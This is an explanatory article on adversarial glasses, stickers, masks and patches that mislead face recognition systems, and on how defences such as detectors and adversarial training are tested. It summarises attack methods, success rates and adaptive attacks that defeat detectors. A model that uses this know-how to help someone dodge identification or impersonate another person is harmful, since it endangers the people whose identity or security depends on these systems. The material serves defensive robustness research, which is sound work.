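# Robust face recognition: defences against adversarial glasses, stickers and masks

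## How does a face recognition system decide, and how can an accessory mislead it?

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in photographs or video. Phones use it to unlock, banks to approve payments, border gates to check travellers against their passports, and police to look for particular people in camera footage. Nearly all current systems use deep neural networks, which are very accurate on ordinary photographs but can be deliberately misled. Someone who knows enough about the network can compute a pattern, print it on a pair of glasses, a sticker or a mask, and wear it so that the system fails to recognise them or takes them for somebody else. Such an object is called an adversarial accessory. Robust face recognition is the attempt to build systems that still give the right answer when someone wears one.

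### From photograph to decision

A face recognition system first finds the face in the camera image and locates a few landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that these landmarks always fall in roughly the same place. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind one of the most widely used face models, uses five landmarks and a crop of 112 × 112 pixels. Alignment affects accuracy. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a rise from 98.87% to 99.63% for FaceNet, an earlier face model, once its developers aligned the faces. Alignment also means that a pair of glasses covers nearly the same pixels in every picture, which helps attackers and some defenders.

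The crop then goes into the network, which turns it into a list of numbers, 512 of them in ArcFace. This list is the embedding. No single number in it need stand for anything nameable, such as the width of a nose. What counts is the direction in which the whole list points, because training arranges the embeddings so that images of one person lie close together and images of different people lie far apart. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

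$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{f(a)\cdot f(b)}{\|f(a)\|\,\|f(b)\|}$$

Here f(a) is the embedding of image a, the numerator is the dot product of the two embeddings, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Most face models scale every embedding to length one. The squared distance between two embeddings then carries exactly the same information as the cosine:

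$$\|f(a)-f(b)\|^2=\|f(a)\|^2+\|f(b)\|^2-2\,f(a)\cdot f(b)=2-2\cos(a,b)$$

This distance ranges from 0 to 4 and falls as the cosine rises, so two images of the same person should have a low distance and a high cosine.

The system then needs a threshold, the squared distance below which it declares two faces the same person. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face models, gives a threshold of 1.445 for one ArcFace model. Since the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.28, or an angle of about 74 degrees. In a space of 512 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine that typically differs from zero by only about 0.04. Embeddings of faces are not random directions, but the comparison shows why 74 degrees can be strong evidence of a match.

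Yang and colleagues chose each model's threshold to give the best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of 6,000 image pairs. The thresholds for the 15 research models in their benchmark range from 1.083 to 1.683, corresponding to angles of about 63 to 81 degrees, so a threshold means little unless you know which model it belongs to. Loosening a threshold produces more false matches, where the system accepts two different people as one, but fewer false non-matches, where it rejects two images of the same person. A bank or border agency would normally set its threshold according to the rate of false matches it can tolerate, which would make it stricter than the best threshold for LFW.

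The process described so far is verification, a one-to-one check of whether two images show the same person. Identification is a one-to-many search for which enrolled person an image shows. The system compares the new embedding with every stored one and returns the nearest, usually only if it also passes a threshold. An attacker who wants to escape verification has to make their own image fail the threshold, but they can sometimes escape identification just because a stranger's stored embedding is nearer than their own.

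Face recognition can also be closed-set or open-set. In closed-set use, everyone tested was known at training time, so the model can have one output per person. In open-set use, some people may be new to the model. A phone maker, for example, cannot retrain its network for every customer, but with embeddings it only needs to store a vector to enrol each one.

### What margin losses add

Developers nonetheless train many open-set models on a closed-set task. During training, the network has a final layer with one vector per person, which acts as a centre for the embeddings of that person's images. Training pulls each embedding towards that person's centre and away from the others. Developers then discard the final layer and keep the part of the network that computes embeddings.

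According to Deng and colleagues, ordinary training of this kind separates the people in the training data but doesn't pack each person's images tightly enough to handle people it wasn't trained on. A margin loss addresses this by making the training task harder. ArcFace adds a fixed 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between an image and its own centre before computing the score. An image 40 degrees from its centre scores as if it were 69 degrees away, so training keeps pulling it closer. CosFace, a similar method, subtracts a constant from the cosine instead, and the older SphereFace multiplies the angle.

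With an ArcFace model trained on about half a million images, LFW faces were on average 28 degrees from their own person's centre, while the nearest other person's centre was on average 67 degrees away. Compared with ordinary training, ArcFace improved accuracy slightly on LFW (from 99.08% to 99.53%) and more on AgeDB-30, a test with wide age gaps between photographs (from 92.33% to 95.15%).

Yang and colleagues found that models with these wider gaps, such as ArcFace and CosFace, were more accurate but not substantially more robust to attack, even though an attacker has further to push. In their comparison, robustness depended more on the network's architecture than on the loss, and larger networks resisted attack somewhat better.

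### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, trace the discovery of such examples to work on image classifiers in 2013. Training a model involves calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, then adjusting the parameters. Attackers usually use the same kind of calculation to find how a small change in each pixel would alter the model's output, then adjust the pixels.

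An attack on a face model aims to change the distance between the embeddings of two images. In a dodging attack, both images show the same person, and the attacker alters one of them until the distance exceeds the threshold for a match. In an impersonation attack, the images show different people, and the attacker reduces the distance until the system accepts them as the same person. Attackers would most obviously use dodging against surveillance and impersonation against a locked phone or a payment terminal.

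Researchers generally consider impersonation harder than dodging, because a dodger only has to avoid being matched to their own identity. Yang and colleagues repeat this view, but when they tested one standard attack on digital images, impersonation took a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 models. A likely reason is the position of the threshold. If the angle between two strangers' face representations is near 90 degrees and the system accepts a match below 74, an impersonator has to reduce the angle by only about 16 degrees. A stricter threshold would increase the change an impersonator needs and reduce the change a dodger needs.

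Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the result. If the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it, the attack is adaptive. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters and has two main options: submit images and observe the scores returned, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Attacks often do carry over to the target, a property called transferability, so keeping a model secret is a weak defence on its own.

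### A small change everywhere, or a large change in one place

Everything so far leaves open what the attacker may alter, and there are two quite different answers.

In the first case, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. This is called a norm-bounded perturbation, because the difference between the altered image and the original, by a stated measure, must stay under a limit. A common measure is the largest change to any pixel value. The changes needed can be too small to notice by eye. With white-box access to the ArcFace model described above, Yang and colleagues found that for half the pairs, changing pixel values by at most 1.72 was enough for dodging, and at most 1.25 for impersonation, on a scale that runs to 255.

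An attacker also could not wear a digital change that covers the whole face. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed whole-face changes that fooled a recogniser every time, altering each pixel by 1.7 on average. When they printed and scanned a computed pattern, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, about thirteen times larger, so printing and scanning would obscure the changes the attack relies on. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also point out in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) that a person in front of a camera can change their face but not the background behind it.

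An accessory belongs to the second answer. The attacker may change only a limited region, but may change it as much as they like. The standard digital model of this is the patch:

$$x_{adv}=(1-M)\cdot x+M\cdot p$$

Here x is the original image, p is the attacker's pattern, and M is a mask equal to 1 where the accessory sits and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can change only the pixels inside the mask, to any value or at least to any colour that a printer can reproduce. The glasses frames in the 2016 experiments covered about 6.5% of the image, or about 3,300 pixels of a 224 × 224 crop.

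Strong colours are more likely than faint ones to survive being captured by a camera, though they may not. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) says a worn pattern has to withstand the effects of the lens, sensor noise, the camera's own image processing, compression, and changes of viewpoint, distance and light. It reports that patterns designed without regard to the camera's processing lose much of their effect after realistic capture.

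Perturbations over the whole image can alter every pixel, but only slightly, whereas glasses, stickers and masks alter a limited area by almost any amount. There is no reason to assume that a defence against the first kind of attack will work against the second. A model trained to ignore changes of 8 levels out of 255 has not been trained on changes as large as a dark pixel turning bright yellow. Much of the published evidence on robust face models, including the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, concerns perturbations over the whole image, so it may not apply to accessories.

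### Printed glasses in 2016 and a forehead patch in 2025

The experiment that started this line of research used printed glasses frames. Sharif and colleagues tested them on two closed-set models, one that could recognise 10 people and another that could recognise 143. They had white-box access to both. Three of the researchers wore the frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera, with a neutral expression and slight changes of pose. Each percentage below is the share of a wearer's photographs on which the attack worked.

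| People the model knew | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked nearly every time. Impersonation depended heavily on who was trying to pass for whom, and the last column shows that the ordinary precaution of requiring a minimum probability before the system accepted a name helped in the weaker cases. Wearer C was an exception. Against the 10-person model, the normal frames failed in all his dodging photographs, and he needed larger frames covering about 10% of the image. The researchers suspect that the model associated glasses with him because he was the only person in their own group of training subjects who wore them.

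The test was small, with three wearers in one room, and the models were classifiers with one output per person. Their thresholds applied to class probabilities, not to distances between embeddings. The results therefore establish that a wearable object can mislead a face recognition model, but are much weaker evidence of how often it would work on an open-set system today. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, reports frames that were more robust and less conspicuous. Other researchers moved on to hats, stickers and face masks.

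*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent trial that is closer to current practice. The researchers tested a printed grey patch worn on the forehead. They aimed only at dodging, and their attack was black-box because they used only similarity scores from the ArcFace model. Ten people wearing the patch walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, indoors and in daylight, moving their heads naturally within 15 degrees. The researchers then searched for each face in a database with ten reference pictures of every participant. ArcFace gave the wrong person in 63% to 72% of video frames, depending on the lighting and the database. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, was wrong in 92% to 99%.

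The FaceNet figure may overstate how well the attack transfers between models. In the digital tests, which counted an attack as successful if it pushed a pair past the verification threshold, a plain grey rectangle fooled ArcFace on only 2.3% of LFW pairs and FaceNet on 15.9%. A piece of another person's forehead fooled them on 5.7% and 68.2%, and the computed patch on 80.7% and 86.4%. The computed pattern therefore accounts for most of the effect on ArcFace, but a large part of the effect on FaceNet may come from putting almost any textured patch on the forehead. The walking trial can't settle this because Kaznacheev and colleagues give no figures from it for an ordinary patch.

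Even if ArcFace is wrong in two frames out of three, a surveillance system that watches someone for a minute may need only a few correct results to identify them. Kaznacheev and colleagues also note that the patch is conspicuous and that they tested no commercial system. However, the patch faced three difficulties that the 2016 glasses did not: its wearers were moving, some of them were outdoors, and its designers had no access to the model's parameters.

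### Where a defender can act

Kilany and Mahfouz sort the defences into two families, those that change how the model learns and those that process the image before the model receives it. For accessories, a finer division is useful. Developers can train the model on attacked faces so that a pattern on the glasses moves the embedding less. They can add a detector that looks for adversarial accessories and turns away anyone it finds wearing one. They can mask the part of the face that the accessory covers in the image, or fill it in with a plausible repair. The operator can photograph the face from several angles, in the hope that one printed pattern will not work from all of them. For some models, developers can also compute a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the decision on a given image.

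## How is the robustness of a face model tested?

Researchers test these defences by attacking the protected model and counting how often it fails. The count depends on the model's decision threshold, how strong the attack is, whether it is designed with the defence in mind, and whether someone physically wears the accessory.

### What the figures measure

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the decision they want. In verification, that decision depends on the threshold. Suppose a pair of glasses raises the cosine between an impersonator's photograph and the victim's to 0.35. A system with a threshold of 0.28, about that of the ArcFace model described earlier, accepts the impersonator, but the same model with a threshold of 0.40 rejects them. A higher threshold makes dodging easier. Someone who has lowered the cosine with their own enrolled photograph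 to 0.35 escapes at 0.40 but not at 0.28. A success rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report the threshold, or the false match rate they used to choose it.

Some researchers instead report the change in cosine similarity. Kaznacheev and colleagues cite a fabric mask that lowered ArcFace's mean cosine similarity by 0.554 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. That is a large shift, but you can't tell from an average how many people's scores crossed the threshold.

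Robust accuracy is the share of correct decisions on attacked images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the popularity of the term to work that measured accuracy under one particular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point near the original image and repeats a small step:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i))\big)$$

Here L is the error the attacker wants to increase, such as the distance between two embeddings of the same person. The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel, α is the size of the step, and Proj trims the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than the limit. To attack with an accessory, the researcher changes only the pixels inside the mask and raises the limit to the full range of pixel values.

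A robust accuracy of 60% means that a particular attack, with particular settings, failed on 60% of the images. Another attack might fool the model more often. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse when tested with AutoAttack, a set of complementary attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running several attacks and keeping the best one for each image. If one attack fools the model on the first half of the images and another on the second half, each has a success rate of 50%, but together they fool it on every image.

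Testers want to know how a model performs under the worst permitted change, but this is usually too hard to compute exactly. They can only search for that change and may miss it, so the robust accuracy they measure is an upper limit on the true figure. Random trials are a poor way to search. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a billion.

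A third measure avoids choosing a limit in advance. For each image, the tester looks for the smallest change that succeeds, then reports the median. The figure of 1.72 pixel levels for dodging ArcFace, given earlier, is such a median. Because a median doesn't show how easily the weakest images can be attacked, the fullest report is a curve of the success rate at every perturbation size, which crosses 50% at the median. The curve also helps check the attack itself. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture, so if the success rate levels off well below 100%, the attack is probably at fault.

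The natural measure of an accessory attack's size is the area the accessory covers, since the attacker can freely change the pixels inside it. A test of one design of glasses therefore measures robustness at only one size.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Suppose a detector rejects people in brightly coloured glasses. Glasses computed only to mislead the recogniser will often be bright, so the detector will stop them. An attacker who knows about the detector will look for a duller pattern that still misleads the recogniser, and testing only with glasses designed without the detector in mind does not show whether such a pattern exists.

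A defence has to be tested against an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use. They assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure when only its key is secret. A defender can keep a small secret, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's outputs.

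An adaptive test can still be weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, none specific to faces. Almost all of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially cut the accuracy of all thirteen without new techniques, in most cases to that of an undefended model. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

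For a recogniser with a separate defence, the general form of an adaptive attack is a joint objective:

$$\min_p\; L_{face}(x_{adv})+\lambda\,L_{def}(x_{adv})$$

As before, p is the accessory's pattern and x_adv is the image that includes it. The first term is low when the recogniser makes the error the attacker wants. For dodging, it could be the cosine similarity to the wearer's enrolled photograph, and for impersonation, one minus the cosine similarity to the victim's. The second term is low when the defence does not flag the image. For a detector, it could be the amount by which the suspicion score exceeds the rejection threshold. The tester varies λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, and counts a success only when the same image fools the recogniser and passes the defence.

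If the defence alters the image instead of judging it, the second term is usually unnecessary. The tester attacks the repair step and the recogniser as a single model. Tramèr and colleagues advise doing this wherever possible and adding extra terms only when simpler attacks fail. Against detectors, they often succeeded by choosing a real image of something else and making the attack image match its features inside the network.

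The attack's objective must also correspond to a real success. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) gives an example from classifiers with spare "dummy" classes, which serve as an easy wrong answer. A standard attack stops once it has pushed the image into a dummy class, which does the defender no harm, so the test overestimates the model's robustness.

Two kinds of defence need special treatment. Some act at random, for instance by resizing the image differently each time, and a pattern computed for one random choice may fail on the next. Testers therefore sample the randomness n times and follow the average gradient, a technique known as expectation over transformation:

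$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

Other defences use a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. An attack that relies on gradients then has no direction to follow, but the patterns that would fool the model still exist. To find them, the tester runs the real step to get the model's output but substitutes a similar, smooth function when calculating the gradient. If the step removes noise, the tester can often calculate the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. If this doesn't work, the tester can use attacks that need only the model's scores or decisions.

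Tests should also be fair to the defence. Carlini and colleagues say an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the limits for which the designers claimed robustness. An attack with adversarial glasses therefore does not refute a claim of robustness to changes of 8 pixel levels, although anyone buying the system would want to know about it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, add that many comparisons use mismatched models, unverified code or unequal amounts of computing, any of which can bias the result.

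### Pasted and worn accessories

In many tests of accessories, researchers paste the pattern into a digital photograph instead of printing it, then give the image to the model. This is quick and lets them test every defence on identical images. Tong, Chen and colleagues argue in *FACESEC* (2021) that robustness to pasted patterns should also be a lower bound on robustness to worn ones, because the digital attacker has more options. A pasted pattern can have any colour in any pixel, while a printed one must still work after it has been printed and photographed.

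Testing with patterns pasted digitally onto face images should make a model look weaker than it is. But this argument applies to the best possible pasted pattern, and testers have only the best one they found. Pasting also leaves out the shadows that real glasses cast, the way they may disturb the alignment of the face, and the new attempt that an attacker gets with every frame of a video. With detectors and repair methods, pasting could even make the defence look stronger than it is. Pasted patches tend to have clean edges and predictable positions, so a detector could learn to recognise those features and then miss a printed object.

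The forehead patch described earlier succeeded less often against ArcFace when worn than when pasted on digitally, but against FaceNet it succeeded more often when worn. These rates are not directly comparable because the digital test used verification and the worn test used identification.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested dodging on a commercial face recognition camera whose model they did not know. Five volunteers held a phone displaying the pattern near their mouths. Three earlier attacks succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials, and two versions of the researchers' own attack succeeded in 48% and 56%. The researchers also included a control that many tests lack: they showed a black screen, a white screen and a random pattern, and the camera still identified the person. Nobody printed or wore the attack patterns, and the patterns had to transfer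 to an unknown model, so the earlier attacks' low success rates don't isolate the effect of moving from digital to physical tests.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that adversarial make-up has proved hard to transfer to real conditions, and Wei and colleagues say that flat accessories are less effective against commercial systems. They also describe attackers who simulate colour errors, bending stickers and changes of light while computing the pattern, or who render the whole face in three dimensions. A digital test that includes such variation is closer to a test in which someone wears the accessory.

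### The crop can look like a defence

Many digital tests use faces that are already cropped, so they skip a real system's first step, which is finding the face. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by running three whole-image dodging attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities. The attacker knew the ArcFace model exactly but did not always know which software the system used to find the face.

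When the attacker and the system used the same face detector, 99% to 100% of attacks succeeded. When they used different detectors, the success rate fell by up to 78 percentage points. The LowKey attack, for example, fell from 100% to 22% when the attacker assumed Centerface and the system used OpenCV. Switching between MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace, which crop faces in similar ways, left success rates at 98% or more. The method of resizing the crop made little difference.

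Thresholds probably explain some of the fall. Croft and colleagues set the threshold for each version of the system so that it would accept 5% of strangers. LowKey images computed for MTCNN had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 with other photographs of the same person when the system detected faces with OpenCV, and 0.33 when it used Dlib. The attack succeeded on 66% of images with OpenCV and 96% with Dlib, although the lower similarity with OpenCV should have made recognition easier to avoid.

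An attacker can prepare for an unknown crop. Croft and colleagues raised LowKey's 66% against OpenCV to 90% by computing the changes over several detectors and resizing methods at once. A fair test should therefore put the photograph through the entire system and assume the attacker knows each step. Otherwise, an accidental mismatch in cropping or resizing will be mistaken for robustness. It is unclear how far this applies to glasses or masks, because the study covered only faint changes to the whole image.

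### FACESEC: four attacks on five models

Tong and colleagues built FACESEC to vary one feature of the attacker at a time. There are four such features:

- The type of perturbation: PGD over the whole image with a limit of 8 levels, or a pasted pair of glasses, set of stickers or face mask. The stickers cover the cheeks and forehead, about 20% of the image. The mask carries a coarse grid of 16 × 8 colours, since cloth can't hold fine detail.
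- Knowledge: nothing, the training data, the network's architecture, or both.
- The goal, which is dodging or impersonation.
- Capability: a new pattern for every photograph, or a universal one that has to work on up to 20.

The five models were VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace. In the closed-set tests, each model had to recognise 100 people from one test photograph per person, so each photograph counts for one percentage point. This table gives the lowest and highest dodging success rates across the five models.

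| Attack | Knows nothing | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (PGD) | 40–87% | 51–92% | 81–100% | 94–100% |
| Glasses | 3–23% | 3–28% | 26–90% | 98–100% |
| Stickers | 0–5% | 1–6% | 8–92% | 94–100% |
| Face mask | 26–30% | 32–42% | 54–83% | 99–100% |

An attacker with full knowledge of the system nearly always succeeded, whatever the accessory. For attackers with less knowledge, knowing the architecture helped much more than knowing the training data. Stickers fooled FaceNet in 92% of cases when the attacker knew its architecture, and in 1% when they knew only the data. These figures may overstate how much knowing the architecture helps, because Tong and colleagues built their closed-set models from publicly available networks. If the attacker's substitute model started as the same public network, it shared more than an architecture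 with the target. Impersonation was far harder. When the attacker knew nothing about the system, no accessory worked more than 2% of the time on any closed-set model.

For open-set verification, Tong and colleagues set the threshold to accept one stranger in 1,000. Attackers with no knowledge of the system dodged VGGFace in 79% of cases with glasses, 67% with a mask and 56% with stickers. The figures for FaceNet were 54%, 62% and 13%. They conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. The accessory results support this, but whole-image attacks succeeded less often than in the closed-set test, falling from 40% to 26% on VGGFace and from 83% to 55% on FaceNet. The two tests also define failure differently, and a strict threshold makes dodging easier.

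When one pattern had to work for 20 people, masks still succeeded in 56% to 91% of closed-set cases, compared with 2% to 62% for glasses and 0% to 61% for stickers. Tong and colleagues also retrained five models with DOA, a form of adversarial training that puts computed rectangles over the faces. Masks fooled four of these models more than 70% of the time. The retrained VGGFace was right on more than 70% of the images with glasses or stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks.

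Tong and colleagues did not test why masks are so effective. Area alone is unlikely to explain it, because the stickers cover a fifth of the image and were the weakest accessory in most closed-set tests. In the table, masks have a real advantage only when the pattern has to carry over to a different model, not when the attacker knows everything. In the universal tests, they also have an advantage when one pattern has to work for different people. The mask's coarse grid of colours may depend less on the details of one network than a finely computed pattern does. It also differs from anything the retrained models saw in training. Masks may also work partly by hiding the nose and mouth, but Tong and colleagues give no results for an ordinary mask, which would settle this. No simple explanation fits the results for FaceNet, where retraining cut the success of masks from 100% to 24% but helped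 considerably less against glasses and stickers.

### The 2025 challenge

FACESEC's researchers chose the models they tested. In 2025, the company Youverse and the University of Coimbra instead invited other teams to submit defences. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reported the results at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). The challenge had one track for detectors that separate attacked images from clean ones and another for recognisers that stay accurate under attack.

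The teams trained on images from ten attacks. Five were variants of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes pixel values in the direction given by the gradient: I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, DI²-FGSM, TI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. The Carlini–Wagner attack, L-BFGS and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the model, JSMA alters the most influential pixels, and an evolutionary attack uses trial and error instead of gradients. The final test used PI-FGSM, which concentrates its changes in small patches, and three attacks the teams had not seen. One of these, SI-FGSM, was another gradient method. The other two were crude attacks that drew a grid of black lines over the face or corrupted the most significant bits of the pixel values.

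The winning entry in the detection track, from the team BioLab, missed 0.19% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones. BioLab's second entry missed 0.16% of attacked images but flagged 17% of clean ones, and Polish Samurai's missed 0.49% and flagged 15.2%. Team-Roma's entry wrongly flagged only 0.43% of clean images but missed 8.73% of attacked ones, largely because of the grid. The fifth detector classified every attacked image as clean.

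The organisers scored recognisers by multiplying (1 − attack success rate) by (1 − equal error rate). The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. Team-Roma won with 0.51, ahead of two entries from Gradient Ascent with 0.42 each and one from SaeidUCC with 0.24. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and includes only the better of Gradient Ascent's two entries.

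| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, dodging | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Bit corruption, dodging | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |
| *Equal error rate without attack* | *4.1%* | *12.9%* | *39.2%* |

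Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) described the results as simple methods defeating systems that had withstood sophisticated ones. That is fair for the recognisers, though the best detectors caught the bit corruption almost perfectly. But the simple attacks also changed the images much more. Flipping the top bit of a pixel changes its value by 128 levels, and a grid hides parts of the face, which would make recognition harder even without an attacker. SaeidUCC had used adversarial training, but its result is weak evidence about the method because its model was already wrong on 39% of unattacked comparisons.

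None of the attacks modelled a worn accessory. The grid and PI-FGSM's small patches came closest, but both were purely digital. The attacks also weren't adaptive, since the organisers computed the gradient-based ones on a separate ArcFace model. Team-Roma defended by blurring each image slightly before recognising it. LowKey, one of the attacks Croft and colleagues used, already includes a blur in its calculations, so an attacker who expected Team-Roma's defence would have known how to allow for it.

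## Does training on small perturbations make a face model robust?

One way to defend a face model is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on altered photographs instead of the originals. They alter each photograph to make the network's error as large as they can, within a limit on how much the photograph may change, and then adjust the network's parameters to reduce that error. They have to compute new altered copies throughout training because each adjustment changes which perturbations fool the network.

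### How the training works

Yang and colleagues write adversarial training of a face model as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\omega,W}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i,\,W\big)$$

Here x_i is a training photograph, y_i is the person it shows, and η_i is the perturbation, which may change no pixel value by more than ε. The network f, with parameters ω, computes the embedding. W holds the centre of each person in the training data, and L is the face loss, such as ArcFace's. The inner problem is the attacker's and the outer one is the developer's. In the RobFR benchmark, the procedure runs as follows:

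1. Take a batch of photographs from CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of celebrity faces.
2. Attack each photograph with nine steps of PGD. Each step changes pixel values by 1 level, and the total change to any pixel may not exceed 8 levels out of 255.
3. Compute the face loss on the attacked photographs and adjust ω and W once to reduce it.
4. Move on to the next batch and compute new perturbations against the adjusted network.

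Nine steps do not find the worst possible perturbation, only a bad one, so the training gives no guarantee.

A variant called TRADES keeps the clean photograph in the calculation. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, write its loss as

$$L_{CE}(g(x),y)+\lambda\,L_{CE}(g(x^*),g(x))$$

where g(x) is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the people in the training data, x* is the attacked photograph, and L_CE is the cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for probabilities. The first term rewards recognising the clean photograph. The second rewards giving the attacked photograph the same probabilities as the clean one, whether or not they are right. λ sets the balance between the two. The inner attack changes as well, because it now looks for the perturbation that moves the probabilities furthest from those of the clean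 photograph.

### The people in the test are new

In ordinary classification, a perturbation is harmless if the correct class still scores highest. Open-set recognition has to work for people who have no class because they weren't in the training data, so a perturbation must not push the distance between two embeddings across the match threshold.

The triangle inequality shows what this requires. If r is the enrolled photograph, then

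$$\Big|\,\|f(x+\eta)-f(r)\|-\|f(x)-f(r)\|\,\Big|\le\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|$$

A perturbation cannot change the distance to any enrolled photograph by more than it moves the embedding. The undefended ArcFace model has a squared threshold of 1.445, which is a distance of 1.20. Two photographs of one person whose embeddings are 40 degrees apart have a distance of 0.68, so a dodger must move the embedding by at least 0.52. Two strangers whose embeddings are at right angles have a distance of 1.41, so an impersonator must move the embedding by at least 0.21. If no permitted perturbation could move an embedding by 0.21, both pairs would be safe, whoever the people were.

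Training with class labels teaches the model to score attacked photographs of the training celebrities highly against their own class centres. The hope is that attacks will then also move the embeddings of new people less, though the training does not directly require this.

Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, put the distances into the training itself. They take a photograph s of one person and a photograph t of another, and compute a small perturbation that brings the embedding of s as close as possible to that of t. Calling the perturbed photograph s′, they then add a penalty to the ArcFace loss:

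$$R=\max\big(0,\;m+\|f(s')-f(s)\|^2-\|f(s')-f(t)\|^2\big)$$

The penalty disappears only when the perturbed photograph is closer to its original than to the other person's photograph by at least m. Zhong and Deng set m between 0.2 and 1.4, depending on the training data. For each pass through the data, they randomly split the people into attackers and targets. They started from already trained face models and usually needed no more than three passes.

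To test the result, they tried to make each of the 13,233 photographs in LFW pass as each of five target people. They set the threshold to accept one stranger in 1,000. The table gives the share of impersonations that succeeded when the multi-step attack could change each pixel by up to 5 or 10 levels.

| Training data | Training method | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | LFW accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
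| CASIA-WebFace | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Adversarial | 5.7% | 49.5% | 99.4% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Triplet penalty | 3.5% | 27.4% | 99.5% |
| VGGFace2 | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| VGGFace2 | Adversarial | 5.5% | 63.8% | 99.5% |
| VGGFace2 | Triplet penalty | 6.1% | 35.6% | 99.6% |
| MS1M | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| MS1M | Adversarial | 20.1% | 62.6% | 99.6% |
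| MS1M | Triplet penalty | 7.9% | 61.4% | 99.8% |

Plain adversarial training already provides most of the protection at a perturbation limit of 5. The triplet penalty makes a clear difference at a limit of 10, except on MS1M, which includes far more people than the other datasets (85,164, compared with about 10,000 in each). When Zhong and Deng fine-tuned their MS1M model on VGGFace2 instead, the attack success rate at a limit of 10 fell to 19.5%.

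The models lose almost no accuracy on LFW, which looks almost too good. The attack was fairly weak, with about 6 steps at the lower limit and 12 at the higher one, always starting from the original photograph. A longer attack might have succeeded more often. Zhong and Deng also tested only impersonation, so their figures don't show how easily someone could dodge these models.

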